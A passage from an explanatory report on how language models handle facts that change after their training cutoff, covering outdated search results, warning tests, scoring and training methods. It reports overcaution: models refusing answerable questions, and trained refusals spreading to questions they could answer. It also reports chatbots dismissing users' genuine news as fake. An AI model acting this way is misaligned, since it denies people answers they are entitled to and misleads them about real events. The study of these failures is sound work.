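A web search can also cause a model that knows the current answer to give an outdated one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. A typical legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers first asked a model each question without a document. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with one short outdated document, drawn from a dated official source, and checked whether the answer changed.

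When the prompt gave only the document and its year, an outdated document made a Llama model abandon 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandon 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could use documents but were poor at rejecting outdated ones.

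Across four open models and four subjects, the rate ranged from 17% for software to 91% for medicine, but those prompts told the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently with the same instruction. A model given that instruction is supposed to follow the document, so the 30% and 37% are a better guide to ordinary search, though they come from only 53 and 51 questions. The rate also seems to count any reply other than the current answer as a failure, including one that hedged between the old and current answers.

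Still, developers have good reason to give such an instruction, since it also helps a model replace its own outdated facts with those from a newer page. How well this works depends on the quality of the search engine.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models could use a document's date to decide if its guidance still applied. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, from one when the guidance was valid to one when it no longer was. With dates alone, models changed their answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether this information came as a sentence or a small table.

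This result is less surprising than the paper makes it sound. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, so a model that doesn't know about a reversal can't tell from the date alone whether the guideline still applies. But these models did know about some of the reversals, and they still put too little weight on the later date. Web pages should therefore state when their content expires or what has replaced it, but few do.

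Ranking results by date as well as relevance gave a smaller benefit. When there were one current and two outdated documents to choose from, it lowered the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points if the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated documents.

### Can a product search too often?

If old pages can overturn right answers, searching for everything isn't safe either. As a hypothetical example, suppose a search finds a current page 70% of the time, only an outdated page 25% of the time, and nothing useful in the remaining 5%. The model follows a current page 98% of the time, and an outdated page overturns a third of its right answers. If *a* is the chance that the stored answer is right, the chance of a right answer after searching is

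0.70 × 0.98 + 0.25 × ⅔ × *a* + 0.05 × *a*

The search raises a 60% chance of answering correctly to 82%, but lowers a 95% chance to 89%. Searching and using the stored answer are equally accurate when *a*, the stored answer's chance of being right, is about 88%. By the formula in the previous section, a stored answer about who holds a post falls to that level about six months after the effective cutoff, if people hold the post for four years on average and the model's knowledge was right at the cutoff.

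A better search engine makes searching worthwhile in more cases. If it finds a current page 90% of the time and only an outdated one 5% of the time, searching helps whenever the stored answer has less than a 96% chance of being right. Whether to search therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on how quickly the fact changes. A product should almost always search for the governor of a state, because an official page is easy to find. Searching for an obscure technical recommendation can do harm if many old copies are online, and a reply that mentions both the stored answer and the page's date may serve the reader better.

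### Misled by the date of a copy

Search tools can attach several dates to a page, and some of them don't show how old it is. A collection date records when a program copied the page. A 2024 article copied today still describes 2024. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this date can mislead a model that has been given the right page.

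The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each labelled with the time of its last revision, and asked about a date after both revisions. In one example, the older version lists the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins, and the models were asked for his team on July 16, 2025. The researchers then set the collection dates to July 16 and July 17 and swapped which version had which date. Nothing else changed, so the right answer was always the Bruins.

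On 595 pages, five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the collection date that matched the question than when the newer version had it. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. The models mostly switched to the older answer. Telling them not to choose by collection date barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages.

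Some newer models, tested on the same 128 pages, did much better.

| Model | Points lost when the older version had the matching date |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B, reasoning off | 30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, reasoning on | 11.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning on | 13.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, reasoning on | 51.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high effort | 0.4 |

The losses for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are too small to distinguish from chance. Reasoning clearly helped Qwen3.5, but Nemotron's result shows that reasoning alone isn't enough. The researchers couldn't turn off reasoning in the two commercial models, so they don't know how much it contributed to those models' success.

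In a further test with 128 invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points at its low-effort setting. Its replies still included the newer answer 99.6% of the time, so the drop wasn't a return to old facts. Many replies failed to match the answer key because they contained extra text, and 21 of 256 mentioned both the old and new answers. Mentioning both could help a reader who wants to know that a fact has changed, so the scoring again marks down replies that come close to giving a warning.

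It is unclear how often this happens in real products. Services such as Diffbot and Firecrawl, which collect web pages for other software, supply collection dates, but Oh and colleagues don't establish how often those dates reach a model. The large losses occurred only when the collection dates were on or close to the date in the question. When the collection dates were months later, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. The dangerous case would be a product that fetches an old copy of a page today and uses it alongside a newer version it saved yesterday.

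GPT-6 Astra's success here and GPT-5.5's failure on medical questions don't necessarily conflict. Astra had both versions of each page and could compare their revision times, while GPT-5.5 had only one outdated document. For the strongest current models, the main risk may therefore be searches that return no current page. Nobody seems to have tested the same model in both situations.

### News that a model rejects

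A model can also reject current evidence even when it has it. During the Maduro case, users reported on forums that ChatGPT called their screenshots of the news fake, according to Levante-EMV. Gemini 3 had done the same with articles from 2025 that Andrej Karpathy showed it. In both cases the evidence came from the user, and some caution about such evidence is reasonable because people do send fabricated screenshots.

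Models seem to reject pages much less often when they have found the pages themselves. In the *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* test, models overriding the evidence caused 123 errors, about 1% of all answers. But few of those questions were about anything as startling as the capture of a president, and a model may doubt a surprising report more than a routine one.

Making models more trusting would cause other errors. The same researchers altered details in questions about real news so that each question contained a false premise. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A developer who trains a model to challenge such premises could easily get more denials like ChatGPT's, because a model that answers from memory can't distinguish a true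 report of an event after its cutoff from a false one. Requiring the model to search before it contradicts a user about a recent event would help with both errors. If the search finds nothing, the model could accurately reply that it can't confirm the report.

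## How can one test whether a model warns when it should?

A tester can mix questions whose answers have changed since a model's training with questions whose answers haven't, and compare how often the model warns in each group. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a warning doesn't change the answer. Most tests score whether a model declines to answer. No published test seems to score warnings about possible change separately from refusals.

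### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose a tester asks three models with the same stored knowledge the same 100 questions, 30 of which have answers that changed after the models' cutoff. All three models give the old answer to those 30 and the right answer to the other 70, so each is 70% accurate. But the first never adds a warning, the second always does, and the third adds one to 35 replies, 25 of which are stale.

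A test can measure the precision and recall of a model's warnings. Precision is the share of warnings that are about questions whose answers have changed, and recall is the share of those questions on which the model warns.

| Model | Warnings | Stale answers with a warning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 of 30 | undefined | 0% |
| Always warns | 100 | 30 of 30 | 30% | 100% |
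| Warns selectively | 35 | 25 of 30 | 71% | 83% |

Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. Warning every time guarantees a recall of 100%, and a model that warned only once, about an answer that had changed, would have a precision of 100%.

Precision also depends on how many answers have changed. The selective model warns about 83% of changed answers and 14% of unchanged ones. If someone tested it soon after its cutoff, when only 5 of the 100 answers had changed, the same warning rates would give a precision of about 23%. Precision therefore isn't comparable between tests run at different times after the cutoff, but the two warning rates are easier to compare.

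### AbstentionBench

The closest existing test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, such as ones that omit necessary information or rest on a false premise. One part covers outdated information and draws mainly on FreshQA, the test with regularly updated answers.

The researchers compared FreshQA's answer lists from October 28 and December 18, 2024, and labelled a question "should abstain" if its answer differed between the two. They meant the dates to fall on either side of the latest cutoff among their models.

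This works poorly for models with earlier cutoffs. Llama 3.3's stated cutoff is December 2023. If an answer changed in March 2024 and stayed the same until the end of the year, both lists contain the new answer, so the question is labeled as one to answer directly. Llama would probably give the old answer, and if it sensibly added a warning, the test would count that as excessive caution. The researchers report that post-training made some Llama-based models abstain too often on outdated information, and labels like these may be partly why.

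A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies. For questions whose answers change with time, its instructions were to accept a reply that either declined because the tested model lacked current information or gave an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the knowledge cutoff. The score therefore counts warnings and refusals together.

The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample drawn from all the general datasets. It was also given each question's "should abstain" label, with instructions not to rely mainly on it, but the label could still have biased the judge towards the expected verdict.

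Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.95 on outdated information, but only 0.74 on a smaller version of the test with 100 questions per dataset. Given the lower score, the researchers seem too optimistic in calling performance on outdated information "saturated", meaning there is little room for improvement. However, the smaller version may contain so few changed answers that a handful of replies caused the difference.

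The questions are also unusually easy to recognise as time-sensitive, because their answers changed within seven weeks. One asks for the "current audience score of the most recent season" of a television series. Qwen2.5 32B declined to give a score, mentioned its "last update in September 2023" and referred the user to the Rotten Tomatoes website.

Better knowledge didn't bring more caution. On FreshQA, models that answered more questions correctly tended to have lower abstention recall.

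### Does reasoning make models less cautious?

Kirichenko and colleagues' most striking finding comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The table shows averages over the whole test for these models and two OpenAI models.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
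| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In the two direct comparisons, recall fell by an average of 24 points while accuracy rose. The reasoning models' intermediate steps often included doubts that were missing from their final answers. For example, s1.1 output a note that a problem about a sliding ladder didn't give the ladder's length, tried several lengths, but still chose one of the multiple-choice answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to flag it.

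The researchers suspect that training that rewards correct, definite answers is responsible, but their evidence is thin. When they followed a Llama-based model through post-training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered average recall by only 0.01 to 0.02. OpenAI's o1 also scored almost as high as GPT-4o, so reasoning doesn't have to cause a large drop.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a newer test, suggests that the problem extends to questions about recent information. It includes questions based on web pages published after the models' cutoffs. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined 45.0% of the unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. But reasoning made the model more likely to answer both kinds of question, as the share of answerable questions it declined also fell, from 30.1% to 4.1%. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well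 the model told the questions apart, shrank from 15 percentage points to 3.

This doesn't contradict the finding that Vietnamese addresses were more up to date with reasoning and a date in the question. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a newer fact that it has stored, but *DeclineCraft* tests models on facts they haven't stored.

### What the 2026 tests measure

*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reply "No Answer" when a supplied passage doesn't settle a question about a particular period. This measures how a model reads a passage, so it can't show whether the model would warn that a fact it has stored may be outdated.

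*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. It then replaces the correct option with a wrong one and checks whether the models abstain more often. The paper does not study changed facts, but its design would suit a test of warnings.

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions even when the right answer was available, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across eight models. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest increases, about 11 points each, and only theirs were statistically significant. So a model that abstains often may still be poor at recognising when it should. A test of warnings could make the same comparison by asking about pairs of similar positions, only one of which has had a new holder since the model's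 training cutoff.

System cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model, also include tests of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers invented facts, errors about the model's input, false premises, and whether the model gives in under pressure. Good results on these tests don't show that the model would warn that a fact that was true when it was trained may have changed since.

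Developers could test whether a system prompt improves warnings, as AbstentionBench did for abstention. Its prompt gave a knowledge date of December 2023 and allowed the model to mention it when relevant. With this prompt, models abstained more often where they should, with little increase in needless abstention. But the prompt also told them to reply "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions, so the test doesn't show whether the date helped.

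### A good warning about a fact that didn't change

Precision counts every warning about an unchanged fact as a mistake, and more careful labels can't fix this. Suppose a football club replaces its coach every two years on average, and someone asks for the coach's name 18 months after the model's effective cutoff. The constant-rate formula given earlier gives a 53% chance that the coach has left. A warning is clearly sensible, but it would count as a false alarm on nearly half of such questions.

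For a post that people hold for four years on average, 69% of equally sensible warnings would count as false alarms. A developer who trained a model to raise the precision of its warnings would teach it to warn only when a change was almost certain.

It is fairer to ask the model for the chance that each fact has changed and compare these forecasts with what happened. The Brier score does this. If the model states a chance *p* for each of *N* facts, and *o* is 1 when the fact has changed and 0 when it hasn't, then

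Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*p*_N − *o*_N)²] / *N*

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. The table applies the formula to the example with 100 questions.

| Stated chance of change | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every fact | 0.30 |
| 100% for every fact | 0.70 |
| 30% for every fact | 0.21 |
| 100% for the selective model's 35 warnings, 0% for the rest | 0.15 |
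| 71% for those 35, 8% for the rest | 0.12 |

The selective model does better in the last row because its forecasts account for how often its warnings are needless and how often it misses a change. Forecasting 30% for everything requires only knowing the overall rate of change, so 0.21 is the baseline to beat.

A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of a change is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 40%, stating 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 0% gives 0.40, and stating 100% gives 0.60.

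The Brier score evaluates forecasts but doesn't determine when a model should warn. That depends on how bad a needless warning is compared with a missed one. Under the scoring assumed earlier, where a needless warning loses 1 point and a useful one gains 9, a model should warn whenever the chance that its answer is outdated is above 10%.

A fair test also needs facts of many kinds. One election can replace dozens of officials on the same day, so a hundred questions about a single government would test little more than one forecast, whether that government is still in office. The answer key must be current on the day of the test, because Jiang and colleagues found that answer keys also go out of date.

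### Can a model state the chance honestly?

Calculating a Brier score requires a probability, which ordinary replies don't contain. A tester could ask the model for one separately, but a model's claims about its knowledge may not match what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions.

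Each model first chose a value, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, from a list. A separate prompt listed every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, so the model's choice showed both its answer and whether it claimed to know it.

GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that it couldn't easily guess by repeating the previous month's figure or always predicting no change in interest rates. It claimed to know only 38% of the full set, but it still chose correctly for 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem with recent facts. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know those dated up to early 2023.

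These facts are fixed once published, so the study doesn't test whether models predict change. Monthly statistics are also harder to remember than the names of presidents, and Llama's knowledge of other subjects may be more recent. But the design would be easy to adapt. A tester could offer each answer twice, once as "probably still true" and once as "probably out of date", and see whether the model's choices match the outcomes. The tester could also check whether a model that gives a 60% chance of a change in a test warns about the same fact in ordinary conversation.

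### What a useful warning contains

Early versions of ChatGPT were known for the stock phrase "as of my last update". Readers can learn from it that the model has a cutoff, but it can be attached to any fact. If it appears before both the capital of France and the name of a company's chief executive, readers can't tell which to check.

A warning can be more useful than the stock phrase, and only slightly longer, if it gives the date of the information, a reason this particular fact may have changed, and a place to check it. A model whose training text ended before PayPal replaced its chief executive in March 2026 could reply: "Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive in early 2026. Companies can replace their chief executives at any time, so check the leadership page on PayPal's website."

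The cutoff date is hard to get right. Pęzik and colleagues found that models can state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from well after their training. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source, and didn't reliably state later facts. Another user got news up to June 2025 from it without search. OpenAI may see these users' reports differently, but they suggest that a wrong date in the system prompt can end up in the warning.

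A model's knowledge of a subject can also end before its stated cutoff. Meta gives Llama 3.3 a cutoff of December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on economic facts had already fallen to chance for facts dated two and a half years earlier. So it is better for a warning to give the latest date at which the model has evidence for the fact itself. If the model can't determine that date, it should warn that the information may be older than its cutoff.

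A warning that gives its reason lets readers judge the risk themselves. "An election was due in November" is much more informative than "this may have changed". The warning should also suggest a suitable source, because a search for an old name may bring up old pages.

Current scoring mostly ignores these differences. AbstentionBench's judge returns only "yes" or "no", so a stock disclaimer gets the same score as a specific warning. *Abstain-R1* (2026) notes that earlier abstention tests weren't designed to assess the explanation that follows a refusal, and its own test also scores that explanation. A test of warnings could likewise check whether the date is right, whether the reason applies to this fact, and whether the suggested source would settle the question.

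### How readers respond to expressed doubt

A warning helps only if it changes what the reader does. In the largest recent experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence telling them to double-check.

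On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence sign at 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence sign at 3.62. This difference is small, but it is about as large as the difference between their ratings of right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). People were bad at spotting errors themselves, so even a weak sign could help if it were reliable, and a misleading one could do about as much harm.

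After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer affected trust. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. This gives developers a reason to prefer caution, although each participant rated only one screenshot and had no decision to make. The experiment also didn't record whether anyone looked up the drug dose.

The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they disagreed about what confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. A warning such as "There is a 30% chance that this post has changed hands" should be harder to misread because it names the event, but nobody seems to have tested such wording.

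*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty to people making decisions with its help. Marking individual tokens increased their agreement with the AI. Showing uncertainty about the relations in an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead of checking. A warning that reads like a complete risk assessment could also discourage checking, so it should direct the reader to a source.

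The wording of a warning also affects how people respond to it. Warren and colleagues describe earlier work in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." affected both trust and reliance, and the results depended heavily on the exact phrase. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from past studies that only some kinds of uncertainty information help. It also observed that people look for sources to verify answers.

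*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they only weakly supported the answers. An old page cited beside a stale answer could therefore make readers less likely to check the answer.

None of these experiments used facts that had changed. A reader may react differently to "this was true in 2025" than to "I'm not sure", because giving a date doesn't suggest that the model is guessing.

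### The cost of too many warnings

If warnings carried no penalty, a model that always warns would be hard to outscore. With the point values used above, its 100 warnings save 270 points and lose 70, for a net gain of 200. The selective model gains 215, only slightly more.

That calculation assumes that readers check every answer that carries a warning. Suppose they will check only 35 answers. With the selective model, they check the 35 answers it flagged and find 25 stale ones. If every answer carries a warning, they have to choose which 35 to check, and if they choose at random, they will find about 10 stale ones.

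No study seems to have measured how quickly people start to ignore a warning that appears in every reply. The closest evidence is about other kinds of caution. Warren and colleagues mention a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject right ones more often.

Too much caution can also deprive people of answers. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) counted how often models abstained even though the documents they were given contained enough information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 25.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 6.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained every time the documents contradicted each other, while many other models relied on one document. The percentages appear to come from only 54 questions in each of two languages, and newer versions of both models exist.

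Even a line about the cutoff can cause needless refusals. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) searched for dates in the system prompt that would lower models' scores on ordinary tests. When Llama 3.2 3B's prompt stated a cutoff of December 2023 and then a current date in 1941, its score on a general knowledge exam fell by 18.8 percentage points, mostly because it refused to answer. Changing the stated cutoff to 1900 eliminated the drop. No real product would give the date as 1941, and models from other developers showed no significant loss. Still, a test of warnings should include questions with fixed answers, such as who wrote *1984*, to catch a model that expresses doubt about everything.

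## Can models be trained to warn or to check?

Training can make a model express doubt or search more selectively, but most published methods train it to detect gaps in what it has learned. The model has learned a stale answer well, so these methods can leave the answer in place or even increase the model's confidence in it. No published method seems to train warnings directly on facts that changed after a model's cutoff.

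### When is checking worth the cost?

A model should check a fact when

chance of change × harm of a stale answer > cost of checking

Suppose someone asks who holds a post 18 months after the model's effective cutoff, and people keep the post for four years on average. By the constant-rate formula, the chance of a change is about 31%. If a stale answer does 10 units of harm and a search does 1 through delay and effort, answering from memory has an expected harm of 3.1, so the model should search. If the person is idly curious and a stale answer does only 0.3 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.09, so the model should not search.

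A warning uses fewer resources than a search, but it helps only if the reader acts on it. Suppose a warning takes 0.2 units of the reader's attention and half of readers then check, while a search removes 90% of the expected harm. The table shows the total expected loss for each choice when the chance of a change is 31%.

| Harm of a stale answer | Answer only | Answer with a warning | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
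| 10 | 3.10 | 1.75 | **1.31** |
| 3 | 0.93 | **0.67** | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | **0.09** | 0.25 | 1.01 |

These values are invented, but there will be a middle range where a warning is the best choice whenever warnings add little burden and readers often heed them. A warning is also the only choice when the product has no search tool, and the sensible one when a search finds nothing newer than the stored fact. Warnings also help with changes that haven't happened yet. A search in October 2026 correctly finds that Josh Shapiro is governor of Pennsylvania, but someone addressing invitations for February 2027 also needs to know about the November election.

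### What current models check without being asked

The rule is harder to apply when the relevant fact is not in the question. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of an editor who wants veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword for a book on programming languages. Tony Hoare would have been an obvious suggestion until he died on March 5, 2026. Suggesting him after that date assumes that he is alive, although neither the request nor the reply mentions it.

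The researchers used Wikidata to find 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, and had a model write requests of this kind. They kept a request only if the model under test recommended the person in all three of its replies without search. They then switched search on and counted a reply as correct if it no longer recommended that person. For comparison, they also asked directly whether the person was alive or still in office.

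The table shows results for deaths. Every model had the same search tool. Low and high effort refer to how much reasoning the model did before answering.

| Model | Direct question, high effort | Request, low effort | Request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 35.5% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.5% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
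| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% |

So the models could nearly always find the news when someone asked for it, and they mostly failed because they didn't search. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68% of the requests at low effort and 23% at high effort, but when it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time. More reasoning helped mainly by prompting more searches. The system prompt gave every model the date and its own cutoff, and told it to search before answering anything potentially time-sensitive. That evidently wasn't enough, probably because a request for a foreword doesn't look time-sensitive.

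The gap was smaller for people who had left office. With the companies' own search tools and high effort, the median model did 27.5 points worse on requests than on direct questions when the person had died, and 15 points worse when the person had left office. Phukan and colleagues think that models are more inclined to check on officeholders because officeholders change routinely. They conclude that a model choosing what to verify should consider both how likely an assumption is to have expired and how much it matters to the answer, which is close to the rule above.

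Death was a real possibility for some people in the test, although the paper calls it a rare event. Hoare was 92, and roughly a fifth of men that age die within a year, so a model that knew his age had good reason to check. For a 50-year-old the chance is below 1%, and skipping the search would often be reasonable. The test can't reward a model for judging when to search, because everyone in it has died or left office. A model that searched for every person it mentioned would score very well, and the score wouldn't reflect the needless searches. The scoring also has no category for a reply that suggests somebody and advises the editor to check.

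Telling a model to verify everything its answer relies on might help, though the researchers didn't test this. It would take a lot of work, because the model would have to list its own unstated assumptions, check each one for every candidate, and then find and check a replacement for every candidate who failed. The researchers propose training models to choose what to verify.

### Teaching a model to express doubt

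In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced the best-known method for training models to express doubt. They had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the key. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where its own answer had matched the key and "I am unsure" where it hadn't. The reply still contains an answer, so this format is closer to a warning than to a refusal, though in their evaluation they counted "unsure" as declining to answer.

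The three tuned models, all LLaMA-type with 3 to 13 billion parameters, declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three collections of unanswerable questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model declined 2% to 12%, even though its prompt allowed it to decline. But these questions contradict common sense or mention invented concepts, so a model could recognize them as unanswerable from the wording alone. The gains were less even on factual questions from unfamiliar subject areas. These were scored by average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The method raised the score from 64.1 to 77.3 for the largest model and lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 for the middle one.

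The effect on stale answers depends on the age of the answer key. If the key is from 2022, a model that answers "Tom Wolf" matches it, and the training teaches the model to add "I am sure". If the key is current, that answer doesn't match, and the model learns to write "Josh Shapiro. I am unsure." This teaches it the newer fact and to express doubt, but not to give a date or a reason. A variant that needs no key asks the model each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. A model that gives the same outdated name all ten times would learn to say it is sure.

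Zhang, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between "sure" and "unsure" is crude. Fine-tuning can teach a model to give more useful detail, as when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 to state the year its answer came from.

Training of this kind also produces needless refusals. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that models trained to reply "I don't know" to unknown questions often gave the same reply to questions they could answer. It identifies two causes:

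- Questions that look alike to the model can carry opposite labels, so the refusal spreads from one to the other.
- The model learns during fine-tuning, so it may come to know an answer that the training data still tells it to refuse.

*GRAIT* (2025) reports the same side effect and tries to reduce it by estimating how much each training example pushes the model towards refusing questions it can answer.

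The first cause would be a constant problem with changed facts. In November 2022, Nevada's governor lost re-election and Wisconsin's won. A model whose training text ends that September has no information about either result and almost nothing to distinguish the two questions. If training labels one answer "sure" and the other "unsure" based on the results, the model can only memorise the labels or learn to express equal doubt about both governors. It would be better to train it on the chance of a change, which was considerable in both states.

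Learned caution can also depend on the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, but a warning that depends on the instruction would be missing from any product whose developer didn't know to include it.

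### Questions about a period with no answer

Zhou and colleagues' *When Silence Is Golden* trains models to abstain on questions about time. One question is who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the right reply is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. This question has nothing to do with a training cutoff, because it had no answer when the period ended and never will. A question about the current governor always has an answer, but the one the model learned goes out of date. Each question in the paper also comes with a passage to read.

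Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on step-by-step reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, using about 2,100 examples for the easier questions and 1,000 for the harder ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A correct "No Answer" scored 1 point, and a correct name scored up to 2. The model scored nothing for answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one.

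The trained model gave exactly the right answer to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did slightly better than the trained model without special training. On the easier questions, the trained model also recognised more of the unanswerable ones than a model that had only been fine-tuned. On the harder questions, it became overconfident and answered many that it should have declined.

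The scoring may have contributed to this. Suppose the model has found one possible name, which is right with probability *p*, and the question has no answer if that name is wrong. Giving the name earns 2*p* points on average and abstaining earns 1 − *p*, so answering scores higher whenever *p* is above one third. The mix of questions also mattered. When 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, the model rarely abstained, but when the share was 50%, it abstained every time.

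The skill didn't transfer to other subjects either. On a general reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions, the small model correctly abstained on 1,266 before training, though it also declined to answer 1,047 questions that had answers. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, it correctly abstained on only 11. Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can therefore almost eliminate abstention on another. A developer who trains a model to give warnings about officeholders would have to check that it still gives cautions about drug doses.

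### Classifiers that trigger a search

Instead of retraining the model, a developer can attach a small classifier that triggers a search. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained four of them on the activations of Llama 2's last layer and left the model itself unchanged. The system asks four questions in order:

1. Does the user want a search? If so, it searches.
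2. Does the request need factual knowledge? If not, it answers directly.
3. Does the answer change over time? If so, it searches.
4. Does the model know the answer? If not, it searches.

This order works well for stale answers because the question about time comes before the one about knowledge, so a model that "knows" the answer is Tom Wolf never relies on that answer.

The researchers compared the system with three others. FLARE searches when the model is uncertain about what it is writing, SKR uses a separate classifier to predict whether the model knows the answer, and Self-RAG trains the model itself to search only when a request needs factual knowledge. The table gives results for versions built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first column comes from a test in which half the questions were time-sensitive and called for a search. The other two come from FreshQA.

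| System | Right decision on time-sensitivity | FreshQA questions searched | FreshQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 50% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Self-RAG | 47.5% | 51.2% | 44.9% |
| SKR | 76.6% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| FLARE | 53.7% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Unified Active Retrieval | 86.7% | 78.5% | 59.7% |
| Always search | 50% | 100% | 65.4% |

FLARE's 53.7% is barely better than a coin toss, which fits the earlier evidence that uncertainty is a poor guide to which facts change. But on FreshQA, searching every time beat all the selective systems. Cheng, Li and colleagues describe every FreshQA question as time-sensitive, but the test includes questions whose answers never change, so some of the searches may have been correct to skip.

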